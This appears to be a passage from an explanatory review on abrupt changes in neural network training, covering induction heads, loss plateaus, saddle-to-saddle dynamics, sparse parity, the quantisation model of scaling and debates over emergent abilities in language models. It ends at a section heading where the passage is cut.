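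Grokking could become more relevant if companies run short of new text and repeat what they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that much longer training on the same data might then lead to better generalisation. *Position*, a 2025 paper on how researchers explain surprising results in deep learning, includes grokking among its examples and argues that there is little evidence that many prominent phenomena of this kind occur in real applications. The film-review experiment in *Omnigrok* shows that a weak form of grokking can occur with natural language, but it used a small classification task and an unusual set-up, very different from training a language model.

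## Following and altering training runs of language models

The best-documented sudden change in language model training is the formation of induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed it in 34 Transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. Their in-context learning score, averaged over many texts, is

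score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. The model then typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and call this 0.4 nats of in-context learning. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with the natural logarithm.

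The score stayed below 0.15 nats until models had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion. In the small models, the change came between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The score hardly changed for the rest of training, and it was about the same in small and large models. Larger models still predicted better, but they gained nearly all their advantage in the first few tokens of a text.

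Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, a short stretch of unusually steep improvement. A change has to affect a large share of tokens to show up in the average loss, since an ability that cuts the loss by 3 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.003. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and never gained much in-context learning.

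Losses on individual tokens show what changed. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would cause both changes.

### Smeared keys and the case for a causal link

Two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, most at twice as many training steps as the one before, so a lot else could have changed between checkpoints. Models might also learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, in which case induction heads would be only one of several new mechanisms.

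To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each key includes some of the previous position's key from the start, so an induction head doesn't need help from a previous-token head:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The experiment covered only these two sizes. Smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the result is stronger evidence about what had been holding in-context learning back than about which heads carry it out.

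Ablation gave stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. The researchers had no ablations for their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
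| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Some induction heads in the 40-layer model did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month and then an animal. These examples were hand-picked, so they make it plausible that induction heads do a wide range of in-context learning, but they don't show how much.

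### Few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads

"In-context learning" often refers more narrowly to few-shot learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this ability depends mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, for instance "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some of these heads in GPT-J do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

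Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function vector heads also tended to score fairly high on induction, which could make induction heads look more important than they are. The researchers therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads reduced it substantially.

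The result was reversed for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads hurt this score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two studies measured different abilities, so their findings are mostly compatible, but the assumption that an explanation of this score also explains few-shot learning no longer holds.

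In training checkpoints of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many of the function vector heads started as strong induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps the more complex function vector mechanism develop. They haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming, and some function vector heads never did induction.

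Few-shot accuracy first jumped at about the time induction heads appeared, then kept improving much more slowly for the rest of training.

### The same mechanism in different heads

Some heads stop performing induction during training while others continue it, so the mechanism can outlast the heads that first carried it out. Induction heads also form in different places in different runs. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares models with 144 heads trained from three random seeds. Together, the models had strong induction heads in 12 places, and no two models had one in the same place. A list of important heads from one model may therefore be useless for another model with the same design and training data, even if both use the same algorithm.

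The starting weights largely determine where the heads form. When three runs started from the body of a model already trained on 100 million words of English, the heads formed in only four places in total, three of which were common to all three runs.

These head starts also suggest how much induction helps prediction. The model that began from English formed induction heads sooner than an ordinary model. While only it had them, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was up to about 30% better. Most of this advantage disappeared as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. However, a model that began from an artificial language of brackets had an advantage of about 15% before either it or the ordinary model had any induction heads, so a head start must also carry over other useful things.

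### Which step holds induction back

Checkpoints can show that two parts form together, but not whether one needs the other to form first. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by clamping, which means holding chosen activations at the values they would have in a finished circuit while the rest of the network trains.

They trained a two-layer attention-only Transformer on a small matching task. The network saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to give the correct label for a third image, which showed the same character as one of the first two. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. At first the network learned only to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which is right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as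 induction heads formed.

Clamping separated three parts of the circuit:

- Attending to the previous position and copying its content forward.
- Matching the current image with that content.
- Copying the label to the output.

When the researchers supplied the whole matching process, copying improved smoothly from the start. Matching also improved much more smoothly when they supplied the other two parts. When they supplied only the first part, the jump still occurred, but after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Each part is of little use until the others work, so training does little to improve any of them at first. The sudden improvement comes from several gradual processes that depend on each other.

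Separating matching from copying also explained why some data delay induction. Only matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and only copying did when there were more possible labels. Most earlier work had focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

The finished network had more induction heads than it needed. The strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the others made up for it. Networks restricted to a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning even when they add little to the finished model. These results come from a tiny network that never saw any text, so the three parts are a good hypothesis about language models but still need to be tested there.

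### What happens during a plateau

Attention was also the bottleneck in a simpler task. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small Transformers to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Given 3, 5, 16, the network should copy the first number and then add each neighbouring pair, which gives 3, 8, 4. The 16-number inputs were new at every training step, so the network couldn't memorise them and the jump wasn't grokking.

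The network soon learned to copy the first number but got the others wrong. During this plateau it tended to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions had also become almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When the vectors at two positions are nearly identical, the later layers have little basis for giving different answers there.

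Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but more of the attention went to the right numbers, and the repetition and similarity declined. To see whether attention was the cause, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the right numbers by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and limited the similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau.

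They also found that a network learned quickly, with no real plateau, when it started with finished embeddings and finished weights for determining attention, but that the plateau remained when it started with a finished MLP layer instead. The researchers found the same repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. This makes it less likely that they are quirks of a toy task, but it doesn't show that attention causes plateaus in those models too.

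### A jump in factual recall

A jump on only a few tokens barely shows in the average loss, so Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured factual recall separately in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained an eight-layer Transformer on short biographies of invented people and measured the loss only on the facts, such as a person's birthplace or employer. The test biographies used new wording, so the model couldn't recall the facts just by memorizing whole sentences.

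The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without knowing anything about any individual. The model began to link people to their facts only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained new models using attention patterns recorded from an earlier run. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau at all. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, because by then attention had shifted away from the person's name and toward words that indicate the type of fact ("was born in"). When little attention goes from the answer to the name, an error in the answer barely changes how the model processes the name, so the model is slow to store anything about the person.

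When some people appeared much more often than others in the data, the model formed the necessary attention patterns sooner and so left the plateau earlier, but it learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training first on biographies of a subset of people and then on everyone's avoided much of this trade-off, and the model had learned more by the end. Zucchet and colleagues think that training on ordinary text involves many similar hidden plateaus, one for each task that needs a new circuit. Their experiments don't test this, because they used biographies of invented people, which are much more uniform than ordinary text.

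### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) altered the training of BERT, a full-sized model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend to grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds".

In all three of their ordinary runs, this kind of attention appeared abruptly, alongside a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the attention was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded it. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

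| Attention between grammatically related words | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With a constant penalty on attention between grammatically related words, the model's grammar never suddenly improved. This is better evidence that the model needs such attention to learn grammar than removing heads from a finished model, which may depend on heads it didn't need for learning. But grammatically related words are often informative for other reasons too, so the penalty probably harmed more than the model's grammar. Rewarding the attention made the model worse overall without improving its grammar.

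The brief early penalty seemed to help slightly, perhaps because it let the model develop other useful strategies first, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Bad timing had a larger effect. Under the penalty, the model improved suddenly in a different way at around 6,000 steps, and lifting the penalty during that improvement produced the worst models. When the researchers kept the penalty on for much longer, the usual jump in grammatical attention didn't return after they lifted it.

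### How much repetition induction needs

Training text also affects whether induction heads form. They are useful only if text repeats itself, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measured how much repetition is enough for them to form. The study used artificial text based on the word pairs of real English and varied its frequency, which is how often a token has already appeared in the passage, and its reliability, which is how often the token that followed it before follows it again.

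Reliability mattered more than the frequency of repeats. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%. At 10% reliability, they never formed, no matter how frequent the repeats were. This makes sense, because copying what came last time makes predictions worse if the continuation is usually different.

Repetition wasn't always enough. In artificial text where each token was independent of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repeats didn't produce heads with the usual attention pattern, though some other measures showed partial signs of induction. Near the borderline for forming heads, they formed only when a few tokens were very common and tokens fell into categories, as words do in natural language.

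Aoyama and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022) on sequences of images and labels. When similar items came in clusters, a property called burstiness, models relied more on the context and less on associations stored in their weights.

### Predicting the jump before it happens

The timing of induction heads is predictable to some extent. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

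updates before induction heads begin to form ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no detectable difference. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the heads form by about 23%, but the model trains on about 55% more tokens in that time because each update uses twice as many. For the Pythia models, with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation gives about 400 updates, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens.

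Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy because both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same batch and sequence sizes. A better test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. The timing also differed little between random seeds.

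The equation works less well for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. They used about a million tokens per update and sequences of 8,192 tokens. For these values the equation gives an onset near 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than any used to fit the equation. Their learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change.

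Aoyama and colleagues have therefore shown that someone could estimate, before a run starts, roughly when a familiar jump will occur, if the set-up is similar to earlier ones. With the total amount of training text fixed, larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but batch sizes above 64 made the final model worse. The equation also requires researchers to know which jump to look for, and none of these studies predicted a sudden ability that hadn't already been seen in other models.

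## Mathematical explanations of sudden change

The equation for the timing of induction heads summarises past training runs but doesn't explain why a network stays on a plateau and then improves quickly. Mathematical theories of sudden change mostly start from the rule that updates the weights and apply it to networks simple enough to solve exactly. They usually treat training as continuous, as if every step were infinitely small.

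### Two weights multiplied together

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x for an input x. Suppose the right answer is always s × x, so that s is the strength of the pattern in the data. Write u for the product ab. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight:

da/dt = b(s − u)
db/dt = a(s − u)

If the two weights start out equal, these combine into

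du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, even though the error, s − u, is about as large as it will ever be. With s = 1 and a start of 0.001, training goes like this:

| Time | u | Share of the starting loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.007 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.2% |

The value of u grows about sevenfold in each of the first two units of time, and nothing new happens at time 3. The loss hardly changes until u is a sizeable fraction of s.

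If u starts at u₀, it takes about ln(s/u₀)/(2s) to reach half of s. With s = 1, this is about 3.5 time units for u₀ = 0.001 and about 6.9 for u₀ = 0.000001, so a starting value a thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. The climb from 10% to 90% of s takes about 2.2 units in both cases, so the jump looks more sudden after a longer wait. A network with a single weight w has no plateau, because dw/dt = s − w is largest at the start. The delay comes from multiplying weights together, as every network with more than one layer does.

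*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived this curve for linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation function. The paper also compared the curve with simulations, including simulations of networks with a curved activation function, which the derivation doesn't cover.

### One pattern after another

A wider linear network can learn several patterns, and with suitable starting weights, each follows its own copy of the equation. Patterns of strength 3, 2 and 1 that start at 0.001 are half learned at times 1.3, 1.9 and 3.5. If they start at 0.000001, the times are 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss curve then has longer flat stretches between drops, so it looks like a staircase.

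On each flat stretch, the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the loss has no slope but some directions lead downhill, like the top of a mountain pass. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the idea to layers that add up the outputs of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, image filters or attention heads. The argument has three steps:

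1. A network with 100 units can imitate the best one-unit network by setting the other 99 units to zero. All its gradients are then zero, although a better solution exists. The best solution of a narrow network is therefore usually a saddle for a wider one.
2. A unit whose weights are all zero gets no gradient, and two units with identical weights get identical gradients. A wide network that behaves like a narrow one therefore keeps doing so unless something disturbs it.
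3. Small differences do disturb it. If one unit or direction grows much faster than the others, the network behaves almost as if it had just one more unit, until it nears the next saddle.

The architecture determines what grows fastest. In a linear network, it is the direction, shared by all the neurons, that matches the strongest pattern in the data. In a simplified attention layer without softmax, a single head grows fastest, and which head that is depends on the starting weights. Each head's growth resembles dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.04. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1.

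Zhang and colleagues used this difference to make predictions, which they confirmed in simulations. Extra neurons barely changed the loss curve of a linear network, but extra heads shortened the plateaus of the attention model. When all the patterns were equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model kept its plateaus but they became shorter. The researchers also gave a linear network large starting weights that pointed in only a few directions. Its loss fell immediately and reached plateaus later, which shows that plateaus don't require starting weights near zero.

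The theory also predicts that the staircase should not appear in some cases. A network with large random starting weights begins far from any narrow solution, so it generally doesn't pass near the saddles. Some tasks need only one unit, so there is no intermediate stage.

Existing proofs apply only to settings much simpler than language models. Zhang and colleagues analysed training only for two-layer networks, and their attention model has no softmax. Gopalani and Hu note that theoretical results of this kind for Transformers assume diagonal attention matrices and starting weights close to zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how deep networks leave the first saddle, where all weights are zero, and proves that along the best escape route a single direction increasingly dominates the deeper layers. It suggests, but does not prove, that the network then visits further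 saddles.

### Circuits whose parts are useless alone

The two-weight equation also gives a rough model of an induction circuit. Here a measures how well the previous-token head marks each position, and b measures how well the induction head uses the marks. If the benefit is proportional to ab, then at a = 0.01 the training signal for the induction head is 1% of what it would be with a finished previous-token head. Supplying that finished head fixes a at 1, so the equation for b becomes db/dt = s − b and the plateau disappears.

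This fits the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which supplying finished parts of an induction circuit either smoothed the jump or made it happen sooner. However, the product model doesn't predict the number of steps.

Each additional part can make the wait much longer. If k parts multiply together and all start at size w, each initially grows as dw/dt = w^(k−1). Starting from 0.001, two parts take about 7 time units to reach 1, and three take about 1,000. Starting from 0.000001, two parts take about 14 time units and three take about a million.

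In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a network that multiplies k separate sums of its inputs. They proved that when k is at least three and there are many inputs, the network's error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of training, hardly better than guessing.

### Hidden progress on parities

The task in that proof is a version of sparse parity, which Barak and colleagues also used to train ordinary MLPs and Transformers. Each input is a row of n numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Any wrong set, even one with two of the three numbers right, does no better than chance, because its product matches the answer exactly half the time.

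The networks mostly trained on new random inputs at every step. Their error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. One might suspect that training was searching at random until it hit on the right set, but several results contradict this:

- A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately. In a million trials, none did.
- Runs that began from the same weights took similar times, even with different data.
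- Widening a network is like running more searches in parallel, but it sped up learning much less than that would.

Barak and colleagues showed that, from the first training step, the gradient can be larger for the inputs that determine the answer. Take one ReLU neuron with five inputs, each 1 or −1 and each with a weight of 1, and let the answer be the product of the first two inputs. The neuron is active when most of the inputs are 1. The gradient for each weight depends on the average of answer × input over the cases where the neuron is active. For the first input, answer × input equals the second input, because the first input appears twice and cancels. The second input is usually 1 when most inputs are. For the third input, answer × input is a product of three different inputs, which is less strongly correlated with the majority. Ignoring signs, the gradients are 0.1875 for each of the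 two relevant inputs and 0.0625 for each of the others.

This difference is called a Fourier gap. A single neuron can't compute the parity, and slightly larger weights on the relevant inputs don't lower the error. But training keeps amplifying those weights until the network can combine them. The gap shrinks as n and k grow, and a neuron like this one needs around n^(k−1) examples to tell the relevant inputs from noise.

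Barak and colleagues made the progress visible by tracking how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This measure rose during the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on noise. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, it doesn't require knowing the mechanism or which inputs matter, but researchers have only tried it on small, artificial tasks.

The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. The proof for ordinary MLPs needs specially chosen starting weights and batches so large that the right inputs stand out after a single step, but in the experiments some networks learned with one example per batch. In wide MLPs that raised each neuron's input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau isn't inevitable.

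Parities are hard partly because no simpler function leads towards them. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this with a quantity called the leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must discover at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ also contains this product but has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly as d^L, where d is the number of inputs and L is the leap or 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a million steps for the product and 10,000 for the sum. The proof covers a class of functions and two-layer networks, which learn the relevant inputs in saddle-to-saddle steps.

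### Many jumps, one smooth curve

If a language model learns thousands of skills abruptly, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a network either has a given one or doesn't.
- Networks learn the most useful ones first.
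- The frequencies with which the data call for them follow a power law, so that skill number k is needed on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose each example needs exactly one skill, and costs a loss of 1 until the network has that skill and 0 afterwards. With α = 1, the first four skills cover 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of examples. The average loss is then the share of examples whose skill is still missing:

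| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |

Learning the 101st skill eliminates the loss on the examples that need it but lowers the average loss by only 0.00006. For large n, the average loss after n skills is proportional to 1/n^α. The individual steps are too small to see, so the curve looks like a smooth power law.

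Michaud and colleagues tested this on a dataset that mixed 500 parity problems. Each problem was to compute the parity of a different set of 3 bits out of 100. Extra input bits identified the problem to solve, and the problems' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped at its own time, while the average loss followed a power law. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the data have the assumed structure. The model doesn't explain why any one skill appears suddenly, but the work on parities does explain it in this case.

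Ordinary text fits the theory less well. In the Pythia language models, the loss on a few tokens fell at a single model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a gradual improvement could always be the sum of several hidden jumps. They also used a model's gradients to group its predictions into candidate skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

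### How long a rare skill takes

Michaud and colleagues assume that, when every training example is new, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer should take ten times as long. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two parity tasks whose frequencies differed tenfold, and the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. Performance on the rarer task began to improve rapidly just after the network finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

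They trace the effect to the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the gradient is learned at a tenth of the speed. A simplified version of Adam uses only the gradient's sign and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose the common skill contributes 1 to the gradient of some weight and the rare skill contributes −0.1. The total is 0.9, so the weight moves in the direction that suits the common skill. Once the network has nearly learned the common skill, that skill's contribution might fall to 0.01. The total is then −0.09, and the weight moves by the same amount as before, but in the direction that suits the rare skill.

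In a simplified model where each skill is an independent direction in weight space, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long to learn with sign-based updates, however rare it was. Plain gradient descent gave the tenfold delay, and Adam fell in between. Most language models train with Adam or something similar, so their rare skills probably arrive sooner than the inverse-frequency rule predicts. The domino effect was clear only for the first few skills and when frequencies differed greatly. Otherwise the learning curves were smoother.

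*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skill frequencies, which the quantisation model takes as its third assumption, from percolation, a mathematical model of how randomly connected points form clusters. In its account, unlike in the quantisation model, networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. Both theories predict a smooth average loss, so only the curves for individual skills can distinguish them.

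### Counting the weights that work almost as well

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can implement the same function. Around a given solution, it measures the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from slower-changing factors, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

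A model with two weights, a and b, shows the difference. If the loss is a² + b², the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so the coefficient λ is 1. If the loss is a², b can take any value, so the settings form a strip. Its area becomes only 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that many combinations of weights work about equally well. For a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises.

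The link with sudden change comes from Bayesian statistics. Given n training examples, the theory assigns each region of weights an approximate cost:

cost = n × loss + λ × ln n

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Suppose a simpler solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a more accurate one but a coefficient 10 lower. The simpler solution has the lower free energy up to about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one does after that. The preferred solution switches even though each free energy changes smoothly. Applying this to a training run requires a further assumption, because gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and doesn't compare all the regions.

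Barez and colleagues describe work by Hoogland and colleagues (2025) in which the estimated coefficient of small Transformers changed at the same points in training as known stages in the formation of their structure. They object that this evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers found the changes after training and matched them with events they already knew about. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. A curve with several bends can also match several events partly by luck.

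A study by Wang and colleagues (2025), which Barez and colleagues also describe, partly answers the objection. It measured a coefficient for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, although the measure uses no definition of those roles. The analysis also led to a previously undocumented circuit for common sequences of tokens that needn't be next to each other. The study revealed a mechanism but still made no forecast, and its method takes a lot of computation and has only worked on toy models.

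*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off by treating learning as data compression. The total to minimize is the length of a description of the rule plus the length of a description of the data given that rule. If a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unexplained, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3, the better rule gives a shorter total after 5,000 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks given more training data switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The experiment compares different amounts of training data, so it provides little evidence about when a switch happens within one run.

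### Where the predictions differ

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that a theory of abrupt learning should predict both when the visible jump happens and the hidden progress before it, and that researchers should test the theory by intervening. The two-weight equation meets this standard for the small network it describes. For language models, the theories disagree on questions that experiments could settle.

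In saddle-to-saddle theory, smaller starting weights make a plateau last longer. The formulas in singular learning theory and compression depend on the amount of data and do not include starting weights. Training the same model on the same data with starting weights of different sizes would show how much of the delay before a sudden change these formulas leave out.

If real attention behaves like the simplified version, models with more heads should also have shorter plateaus. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size didn't detectably affect when induction heads appeared, which is evidence against the prediction holding for language models. This evidence isn't decisive, because models of different sizes also differ in depth and often in learning rate.

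The theories also describe different sequences of events. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network gains complexity one stage at a time, whereas a network that groks fits its training examples first and simplifies later. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) analyses the latter sequence in deep linear networks with weight decay, where fitting is fast and simplification slow. Both sequences can occur, under different conditions. Small starting weights favour building up from simple solutions, while weight decay can keep simplifying a network that already fits its data. An abrupt fall in loss could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in complexity, and the loss curve alone can't show which.

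## Jumps across model size and the effect of the measure

Researchers also report sudden abilities when they compare finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

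For example, on a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until 68 billion. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected this was because it was designed to read text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which also reads in only one direction, later did better than guessing at 540 billion weights.

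Whether a model can do a task depends on more than its size. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion weights, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But an exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer of n tokens is the per-token probability raised to the power n. For a ten-token answer:

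| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that gets half its tokens right would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, even though it has made substantial progress on the task. Errors in real models aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only approximate.

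Multiple-choice accuracy can jump for the same reason it does in grokking, which is that the score on a question changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the right option becomes more probable than the others. As with GPT-2, gaps between model sizes can make jumps look even sharper. At the time, OpenAI offered outsiders four GPT-3 models, none of which had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

### What happened when the measure changed

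Schaeffer and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers to problems that involved multiplying two-digit numbers or adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also repeated the exact-match test with many more questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts.

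For other models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This count is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 experiment, because if most tasks use these measures, most jumps would appear under them even if the measures didn't cause the jumps. BIG-Bench also has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, measure and model family, so a few should look like jumps by chance.

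Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. They concluded that some reported jumps in ability come from the choice of measure, but they did not rule out real jumps in language models.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They pointed out that they couldn't predict from this at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

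### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

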